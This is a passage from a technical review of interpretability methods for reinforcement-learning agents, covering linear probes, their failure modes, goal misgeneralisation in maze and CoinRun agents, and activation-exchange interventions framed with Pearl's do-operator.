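# Causal intervention methods for studying the policies of trained reinforcement-learning agents

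## The agents, their policies and the tools for looking inside them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more of them. Current agents are usually neural networks with a great many adjustable numbers, and nobody specifies what those numbers should compute. Causal intervention methods are experiments on the trained network. The researcher changes something inside it, lets the rest run as usual and checks whether the agent behaves as a hypothesis about its workings predicts. Much of this work uses games and puzzles because their rules are exact and a researcher can easily build two situations that differ in one detail.

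### Policy, value and reward

At each step of an episode (one game, or one attempt at a maze), the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze. The network turns the observation into a probability for each available action, and the program draws one action from those probabilities. The action changes the environment, which returns a reward, often zero, and the next observation. The policy is the function from observations to action probabilities. If the agent has a memory, its policy depends on everything it has observed since the episode began.

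The same network commonly has a second output, the value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onward. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) give the usual definition in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The return from time t is the sum Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The value is the expected return, given what the agent has observed, if it keeps following its current policy.

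Actor-critic training uses both outputs, with the policy as actor and the value function as critic. After the agent acts, training compares the return that followed with the value the network predicted. If the return was higher than predicted, the action becomes more likely in that situation, and if it was lower, less likely, in proportion to the difference. Only the policy output selects actions, so a change inside the network can shift the value estimate without changing behaviour.

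Training of this kind is model-free, meaning the agent has no separate component that predicts what the environment will do next. Model-based agents such as DeepMind's MuZero have one and search through its predictions before they move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model-free network can still learn to form and evaluate plans internally. That question motivates most of the Sokoban experiments.

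### Layers, channels and memory

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. One complete run from observation to output is called a forward pass. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the layers produce, differ from one input to the next.

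In a convolutional layer, the activations form a stack of grids called channels. The network computes each channel by sliding a small block of weights, often 3×3, across the grids of the layer below, so the same rule applies at every position. A location in a channel therefore tends to correspond to a location on the board or screen. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a version of DeepMind's self-taught chess program in which each of the 20 main layers has 256 channels of 8×8, or 16,384 activations per layer.

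Some networks also have a recurrent state, a set of activations that they carry over from one time step to the next and combine with the new observation. If an experiment changes this state, the change can persist into later moves. Feedforward networks carry no activations over between steps.

Researchers can read every weight of a trained network, but the weights alone explain very little. Training rewards good outcomes without specifying how the network should produce them, and a weight has meaning only through the activations it connects, which come without labels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work labelling activations takes. The researchers inspected by hand all 96 channels in the main state of a small Sokoban network. Most tracked the routes of boxes or of the agent, but 21 showed no pattern they could name. The researchers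 could read some of the weights as rules for extending a route by one square, but only once they knew what the channels connected by those weights stood for.

### Concepts and linear probes

To study what a network represents, a researcher must first define precisely what it might represent. In this literature, a concept is a rule that assigns a value to every state. McGrath and colleagues give the example of the bishop pair, which has the value 1 if the side to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of their other concepts come from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and piece mobility.

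Concepts can have more than two values, such as the number of targets in Sokoban that still lack a box. They can also describe the agent's future actions. Bush and colleagues define "Box Push Direction", which labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or with NEVER if there is no such push. They can assign these labels only after the episode has ended, because the correct label depends on the agent's later moves.

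A linear probe tests whether a concept can be decoded from a layer's activations. The researcher runs the agent through many states, records the activations h, labels each record with the concept's value and fits weights w that predict the label. The probe predicts the label from a single score, the logit w·h, which is the sum of each activation times its weight, usually plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−logit), converts the logit into a probability.

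Suppose a layer has three channels and the concept is "the agent will push a box to the right off this square". The fitted weights are w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5). At a square with activations h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), the logit is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0, and the probe assigns "yes" a probability of about 95%. At a square with h = (0.1, 1.2, 0.4), the logit is −0.85 and the probability is about 30%.

A probe for several classes has one list of weights per class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The single-square probes of Bush and colleagues take 32 channels as input and have five classes, so each has only 160 weights. They are deliberately small so that they can do little computing of their own and can succeed only if the answer is already more or less explicit in the activations. Even so, as McGrath and colleagues say of their own results, probing measures correlation, not causation.

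### The maze, Sokoban and chess networks

Studies in this field repeatedly use three networks. The first steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task in this form, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later examined the internal workings of one of the trained agents. The mazes lie on a grid of up to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two squares. The agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image and can move in four directions or do nothing. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The network is feedforward, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, mainly weights). The agent trained on 100,000 generated mazes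 in which the cheese always lay in the 5×5 region at the top right. Most interventions target a point about halfway through the network, where 128 channels of 16×16 hold 32,768 activations.

The second agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to look well ahead. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8×8 squares. Guez and colleagues designed the network family, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent state. The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs them three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of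 the test levels from the easiest set.

The DRC(3,3) agents in the later studies share this design but are not all the same network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released one with 1.29 million parameters. It receives the level, including the border walls, as a 10×10 image with one pixel per square. It loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off and gains 10 for finishing. Bush and colleagues trained their own agent, which receives a symbolic 8×8 board. A finding that holds in both agents is thus a small replication, though percentages from the two are not strictly comparable. These agents were attractive to study because Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that six extra steps of computation before the first move raise the success rate by 4.7%, which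 is roughly what one would expect if the network used the time to plan.

Leela Chess Zero, the third agent, is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's recipe. Its network takes a position and produces a policy over legal moves and a value for the position. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the search repeatedly walks down the tree of positions, preferring moves that have scored well so far and seldom-tried moves to which the policy gives a high probability. It then plays the move it has visited most. The engine plays against itself this way, and training pushes the network's policy towards the search's choices and its value towards the results of the games. Because the search looks ahead, its moves are somewhat better than the network's first guess, so copying them improves the network.

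Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without search, using one forward pass per position. Used this way, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, the architecture of most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares in place of channels, and components called attention heads move information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final lists for the piece's starting and landing squares. Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, point out that such a layout helps interpretability because researchers can attribute activations directly to board squares. Leela is only indirectly a reinforcement-learning agent, however, because this version learned by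 imitating the search results of an earlier model and not from its own games.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The maze agent is famous for a failure reported by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a mouse with the cheese always exactly in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still ran competently through the maze to the empty corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new environment keeps its capabilities but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or wanders about without pursuing anything. Under their formal definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if, in the new environment, it gets low reward and its behaviour is more probable on the assumption that it is optimising some reward function than on the assumption that it is an unoptimised mechanism.

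The cause is an ambiguity in training. As long as the cheese lies in the corner, the intended goal of reaching the cheese earns the same reward as reaching the corner. The same team trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right and often ran past the coin when the team moved it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this remedy requires the designer to foresee the ambiguity. Random variation in general is a weaker protection. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that standard training on randomised grid worlds still produced misgeneralisation. Training methods that aim to minimise the worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward were more robust, though not in every case.

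Watching an agent may not be enough to identify its goals. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted "move right", but at first it also fitted "move to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the former. The mouse with the 5×5 training region, studied by Mini and colleagues, does not always go to the cheese or always go to the corner. In about 5,200 new mazes where the routes to the two diverge, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the fork. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals and to switch between them according to the layout. Even an accurate description of this kind covers only the mazes that somebody has tried. Researchers would like to find what represents the cheese or the corner inside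 the network and learn how it drives the moves, because that might let them predict what the agent will do in untested situations.

### From saliency maps to circuits

The first tools for looking inside game-playing agents produced heat maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed, which gave a saliency map of the regions that matter to the decision. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They also tested the belief, common among observers, that agents playing Breakout aim the ball at tunnels in the brick wall. If that were so, the bright patch on the map should have followed the tunnel when they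 moved it, but it did not. Probing let researchers ask more exact questions. McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, then extracted concepts that were new to human players and tried them out on four grandmasters. Neither line of work explained how a network computes a concept or turns it into a move. In a series of open problems that began in December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called for studies that do this by identifying circuits, the particular components that together produce a behaviour. The instalment on reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI*, proposes studying the agents with misgeneralised goals, a small version of the Sokoban planner and Leela.

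## Why a successful probe does not show that a policy uses a concept

If a probe predicts a concept accurately, a researcher can recover that concept from the activations. Researchers usually also want to conclude that the policy chooses its actions partly because of that information. This conclusion requires that the network already computes the concept, so that the probe doesn't have to compute it from other information in the activations. The probe must also respond to the concept itself and not to something that usually accompanies it, and the layers that lead to the action probabilities must use the information the probe detects. The probe can still be accurate when one or more of these conditions fail.

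### Four ways to be wrong

A probe may compute the concept itself. In Sokoban or chess, the input shows the whole board, so it determines every fact about the current position. A large enough probe could learn to solve a maze from an image of it, or from activations that preserve the image. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

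A probe may also read a feature correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. In the mazes where the cheese always lay in the top-right corner, a probe for the direction of the cheese could score perfectly by reading the direction of the corner. Testing it on new mazes of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two directions match there too.

Even a correctly identified concept may have no effect on later layers. Training adjusts a network to earn reward, which puts little pressure on it to remove harmless information. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a probe predicted the agent's movements with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 72.3 out of 100. But edits along the probe's direction changed the agent's action as intended only 7.1% of the time.

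In an actor-critic agent, the value function may use a concept that the policy ignores. In the Sokoban agents, both draw on the same recurrent layers, so probing those layers cannot show which one uses the information. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's part of the training signal dominates, shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

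*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether to accept each part, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are still to come. The researchers then trained agents on Procgen, a suite of video games, with the actor and critic either sharing features or each having their own. Compared with the shared features, the critic's separate features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. A successful probe for level identity in a shared network might therefore be detecting information that mainly helps the critic. The separation is far from complete, however, because information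 about the value rose in both sets of separate features, by 37% in the actor's and 41% in the critic's.

### Baselines and what they leave open

The simplest way to check that a probe is not computing the concept itself is to train an identical probe on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues did this for their Sokoban concepts, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better than the baseline. When they widened each probe's input from one square to a 3×3 patch, the baseline improved considerably and the probe on activations hardly at all. This suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information from neighbouring squares and stored it at the square concerned. But a linear probe that sees nine squares of the board is a weak baseline for a concept that depends on the agent's route through the whole level. Beating it shows that the network has done some useful computation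 before the probe. It does not rule out that the probe is reading a correlated feature, and it does not show what the network does after the probed layer.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check, called a control task. Their original case was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes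 did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising. A counterpart for a board game would give each local arrangement of pieces a fixed random label.

Selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble natural language and is trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task falls sharply when the probe uses activations from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. This suggests that control accuracy depends on the network that supplied the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

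*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines decodability as selectivity and tracks it during the training of two Pythia language models. The paper compares decodability with the sensitivity of the training loss to changes along the probe's directions, after subtracting the same quantity for a control task. For several concepts, decodability rose and then plateaued, while this sensitivity peaked and then declined. A probe can therefore remain selective while the training loss becomes less sensitive to changes along its directions.

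Researchers can also probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, especially in convolutional networks, so a probe that does equally well on the untrained copy has not detected anything learned. If the probe does better on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to read, but this may be because the critic uses the concept or because it is a by-product of learning something else. Bush and colleagues also trained new probes on checkpoints saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Probe scores rose together with the number of additional levels the agent could solve when given five extra steps to compute before moving. This is better evidence than a single comparison with a random network, because it links the concept to a particular ability. But many things improve early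 in training, and two of them can rise together without one causing the other.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers usually cite *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) for the argument that a property can be decoded from a model's activations even if the model does not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this argument into an experiment on the language model BERT. They reasoned that if a model uses a property to predict words, removing the property from its activations should make the predictions worse.

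To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Since any deletion might do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

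To remove fine-grained parts of speech, the procedure removed 585 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. When the researchers supplied the correct tags again and retrained the final stage, accuracy returned to 92.7%, so the loss of the tags explains most of the damage. A probe could also detect the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label, but removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal, although six are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

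The phrase result also depended on the task. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, but the words were visible in the experiment above. With hidden words, removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. The property thus seems to have contributed slightly to the task BERT was trained on. An agent's policy could likewise ignore a concept in the states a researcher tested but rely on it in others.

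If removing a feature doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used a dataset in which the right answer depends on exactly two known features. In one model, deleting both features left accuracy practically unchanged at about 80%, and even deleting the information about the answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. They think the likely explanation is that the activations hold redundant copies of the information across many dimensions, and the method deletes too few dimensions to remove them all. The same problem could affect the original finding about phrases, for which Elazar and colleagues removed only 36 directions.

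### How a probe can point in the wrong direction

Even when the network uses a concept, a probe can decode it well and still find the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this failure to the way researchers fit probes. They analyze probes that predict a number, such as a distance or a year, by least squares.

Take n recorded activations and describe each by its coordinates along the principal directions. These are perpendicular axes chosen so that the coordinates on different axes are uncorrelated across the dataset. Subtract the mean from every coordinate and from the target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error contains no terms that mix two axes, and the best weight for each axis can be found separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j on one axis, fⱼ the target for that example and w the weight. Ridge regression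 chooses the w that minimises

Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²,

where λ is a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Σzⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0, and therefore w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing top and bottom by n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the sample, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

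An axis unrelated to the target has zero true covariance with it, but in a sample of size n, chance produces a covariance of typical size σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the formula divides this by σᵥ², which gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σᵥ√n). This weight is larger when the activations vary less along the axis.

In an example with n = 8,000 and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an unused axis has a variance of 0.0001, and a used axis has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target. A ridge penalty of λ = 800 adds λ/n = 0.1 to the denominator of each axis's coefficient.

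| Axis | Variance | Covariance | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | about 0.00011 | about 1.1 | about 0.001 |

Without the penalty, the unused axis gets more than twice the weight of the used one. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the unused coordinate is typically about 0.01, so a weight of 1.1 shifts a prediction by only about 0.01. But it matters a great deal when a researcher edits activations along the probe's direction. Suppose there are 100 unused axes like this one, and the researcher makes the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1. If the probe had weight only on the used axis, the edit would move the activations 2 units along it. With the 100 unused axes included, the edit moves them only about 0.004 units along the used axis, and almost all of the movement is in directions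 that don't affect the network's output. With λ = 800, the edit moves them about 2.2 units along the used axis.

As the penalty strength λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so an axis unrelated to the target gets no weight, however much it varies.

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on two networks. One is a four-layer toy transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, and probes can decode those probabilities from the network. Since the correct prediction is known for every set of probabilities, the researchers could edit the activations and measure how far the new output was from the correct one. The ordinary least-squares probe had a decoding error of 0.00009 and an intervention error of 0.21. A ridge probe decoded about 40 times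 worse, with an error of 0.004, but its intervention error was only 0.002. The data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise cannot explain this case, and the researchers leave open where the small covariances came from. Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal the problem either, because the least-squares probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe.

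The other network is Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The probes decoded a person's year of birth from 4,096 activations on 8,000 prompts. The researchers replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The squared error was 13.7 with the least-squares probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the ridge probe. A direction trained on the results of interventions, using distributed alignment search, reached 6.4, so even the best direction gave only partial control. In this network, a held-out test did show a problem with the least-squares probe, whose decoding error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new prompts.

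Neither network is a reinforcement-learning policy. The derivation also covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas Bush and colleagues, like most researchers who use probes, fit logistic ones. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained their Sokoban probes with a different penalty, which they set by how well the probes predicted held-out data. It is therefore an open question whether the same failure weakens probe directions in game-playing agents. The failure is still a reason to distrust null results. If an edit along a probe's direction changes nothing, the network may still use the concept, but along a direction the probe missed.

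### Language-model agents that represent values without acting on them

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test in agents of the gap between representing a concept and using it. It studied three language models, two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, instructed to act step by step in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5×5 map with obstacles and sees only the four neighbouring cells, although its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a request. The agents often repeated themselves. The smaller Qwen model alternated between the same two actions at some point in 81% of its Grid episodes.

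The researchers asked whether such an agent lacks the information that another action would be better. In Grid, they scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each candidate product and averaged the final rewards. Linear probes then predicted the best action from activations recorded before the model began its answer. In Grid, the probes also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle required a detour, so they were not relying only on the straight-line direction to the goal.

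The probe and the policy often disagreed, and when they did, the probe was usually right. The table gives the share of decisions on which only one of them picked the better action. Its last column shows the effect of the intervention described below, measured by success rate in Grid and average reward in WebShop.

| Environment and model | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Outcome before and after steering |
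|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

These figures alone do not show that the models had evaluated the actions. Luo and colleagues trained the probes on the correct rankings and compared the probes with rules of thumb, such as straight-line distance and word overlap with the request. A probe on the raw prompt or on an untrained network would have been a stricter comparison, particularly in Grid, where the prompt contains the whole known map.

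When the researchers pushed activations along the probe's direction by the amount the probe implied, the models' preferences hardly changed at any layer. They then tried a method they call natural value transport. In Grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, recorded how the activations and the decoded distances changed, and fitted a linear map from changes in value to changes in activation. In WebShop, they did the same with pairs of products. Edits built this way shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, mostly in late layers, and random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern. When the researchers applied the value transport edits during whole episodes, outcomes improved in all six cases, though the two smaller gains in Grid were six and nine extra maps out of 100.

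The contrast between the two kinds of edit fits the analysis of Emneby and colleagues. In WebShop, where value is a single number, natural value transport weights each activation in proportion to its covariance with value, as does a least-squares probe with a very large penalty. An ordinary probe can weight the activations differently. Some activation changes that accompany value do move the policy, so the study's title cannot mean that the models ignore everything related to value. The edits may also change more than value, since marking a cell as blocked alters what the model represents about the map. The study shows that a model can contain enough information to rank its options and still choose the worse one.

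### What probes are good for

Probes are still useful for deciding which concepts to test with interventions. Researchers can probe for any number of concepts using one set of recorded episodes, whereas an intervention needs new runs of the agent for every concept, layer and strength. Elazar and colleagues treat their own method as an extension of probing, and they begin with a probe because there is no point in removing information that is not there. A failed linear probe does not rule a concept out, since later layers can combine activations in non-linear ways, but it does make the concept a lower priority for intervention.

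Probes also help researchers find the mechanism. The Sokoban probes combined information from the network's movement channels before Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) identified those channels and labelled them by hand.

Finally, a probe's weights give a direction that researchers can test by intervening on the network. Bush and colleagues added their probes' weight vectors to the agent's activations to change its plans. Emneby and colleagues trained about a dozen ridge probes only to decode, and used interventions only to choose the penalty. In both networks, the chosen probe's direction was within 30 degrees of the direction found by training on interventions, while the least-squares probe's direction was almost perpendicular to it.

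## Stating the claim so that an intervention can refute it

A toy policy can move left or right to reach a goal. Two of its units (single activations), h1 and h2, both equal 1 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The policy moves left with probability P(left) = σ(4·h1 − 2), where σ is the logistic function, so P(left) is σ(2) ≈ 0.88 when the goal is on the left and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 when it is on the right. A probe on either unit identifies the goal's side without error. Because the units always agree on ordinary inputs, collecting more of this data would not show which unit affects the action.

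Two interventions are enough to tell them apart. With the goal on the left, replacing h2 with 0, its value when the goal is on the right, leaves P(left) at 0.88. Replacing h1 with 0 instead lowers P(left) to 0.12. The formula makes this outcome obvious, but nobody has such a formula for a trained network, so the researcher has to decide in advance what to change and which results would count against the hypothesis.

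### From a claim to a prediction

"The policy uses concept C" is too loose to test. If changing h2 has no effect, a defender of the claim can reply that the policy reads the goal's side from another unit, and in the toy policy that is true. A testable version specifies the concept, the place in the network, the change the experimenter will make there, the actions that should follow, and the result that would refute the claim.

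Suppose a researcher thinks that the maze-solving mouse uses the position of the cheese. The concept is the square that holds the cheese, and the place is a named set of channels halfway through the network. The change is to overwrite those channels with activations from the same maze with the cheese moved to a different branch. If the claim is right, the probability that the mouse takes that other branch at the fork should rise by at least, say, 0.3. If it rises by less than 0.05 on average, the claim about these channels is false, although the network may still use the cheese's position elsewhere. The claim also fails if the mouse only becomes erratic, since damage to almost any part of the network could cause that. Results between the two thresholds are inconclusive, and it is best to say so before running the experiment.

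The prediction should also state which situations it covers. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room. The agent succeeded 96.5% of the time in the usual test rooms. When they moved the reward, its success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. "The agent goes to the reward" therefore described its behaviour well only when the reward was in the southern quarter.

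### Where to intervene

An experimenter can change the agent's environment, the image it receives, its network's activations or weights, or its training objective, and each change answers a different question.

| Level | Example in the toy policy | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Move the goal to the other side | Whether behaviour depends on the goal or on something that usually accompanies it |
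| Observation | Leave the goal in place but show it on the other side | Whether the action depends on that part of the input |
| Activations | Give h1 or h2 its value from another run | Which internal quantity affects the action |
| Weights | Change the weight on h1 from 4 to 0 | Whether a connection matters, for every input at once |
| Training loss | Make starts with the goal on the left more common | How the network depends on what the agent trained on |

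Changing an observation differs from changing the environment because the rewards and later observations still come from the unaltered environment. A weight change applies to every input throughout the episode. With the weight on h1 set to 0, for example, P(left) is 0.12 wherever the goal is.

To establish that a particular unit carries a particular concept to the action, a researcher needs both experiments that change the environment and experiments that change the activations. Moving the goal changes h1 and h2 together, so it cannot show which of them matters. Changing h1 directly shows that h1 matters, but not whether it represents the goal or some landmark that is always next to the goal.

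Sometimes an agent keeps information in its position in the environment rather than in its network. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents, one with recurrent memory and one without, in a wide corridor where a grass or sand tile at the start indicated which way to turn at the far end. Each agent could see only one tile around itself, yet both chose the correct end at least 97% of the time. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall just before the turn, the agent with memory still chose correctly in 99.6% of runs, but the agent without memory did so in only 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other. It had been keeping track of the cue by walking along the wall on the correct side. A probe could probably have decoded the cue from this agent's activations, since they reflect which wall is nearby, and a researcher might have mistaken this for memory.

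### The do-operator and the average causal effect

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an experimenter replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves everything else to run as usual.

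In the toy policy, P(left | h2 = 1) is 0.88, because h2 equals 1 only when the goal is on the left. If the goal is equally often on each side, P(left | do(h2 = 1)) is 0.5, since fixing h2 leaves the policy moving as it would have anyway. For h1, both probabilities are 0.88. The average causal effect of a unit h on moving left is

ACE = P(left | do(h = 1)) − P(left | do(h = 0)),

which is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for h1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for h2.

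Observed and interventional probabilities differ when a third factor, called a confounder, influences both X and Y. Déletang and colleagues created one deliberately. Their agents had to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze, where one type of floor always went with a pill on the left and the other type with a pill on the right. Agent A trained only on these two combinations, and agent B on all four. In mazes with the usual pairing, both went to the pill about 99% of the time. The experimenters then switched the pill's location at random, and in separate runs the floor. Subtracting the probabilities they report gives these average causal effects on the choice of end:

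| Variable changed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the pill | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Type of floor | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Agent A was following the floor. The estimates come from 1,000 runs, so the effects of 0.01 are within sampling error of zero.

Statisticians can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone. With R for the pill's location and F for the floor, the adjustment formula is

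P(left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

The adjustment formula weights each floor by its overall frequency, whereas ordinary conditioning uses its frequency among mazes with the pill on the left. Agent A almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so the sum comes to about one half. But one of its terms requires mazes that combine a pill on the left with a floor that never appears with it in the usual mazes, so the experimenters had to create them.

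### Exchanging activations

In a neural network, the experimenter can carry out do() exactly by overwriting an activation and computing the remaining layers. The value usually comes from another run. Let x be the observation the agent actually receives, called the base, and x′ a second observation, called the source. The intervention h(x) := h(x′) runs the network on x but gives the component h the value it takes on x′. For an action a and policy π, the effect is

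π(a | x, do(h := h(x′))) − π(a | x),

and the average causal effect is the mean over many pairs. The pairs need a consistent direction. In the toy policy, exchanging h1 changes P(left) by −0.76 when the base has the goal on the left and by +0.76 when it has it on the right. A researcher who mixes the two kinds of pair gets an average of zero for the unit that controls the policy.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the same exchange to measure how much of an input's influence passes through a component. The total effect of changing the observation from x to x′ is π(a | x′) − π(a | x). The indirect effect through h is the part of π(a | x′) that disappears when h goes back to its old value:

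π(a | x′) − π(a | x′, do(h := h(x))).

When the goal moves from right to left in the toy policy, the total effect on P(left) is 0.76. The indirect effect is 0.76 through h1 and zero through h2.

### Necessity and sufficiency

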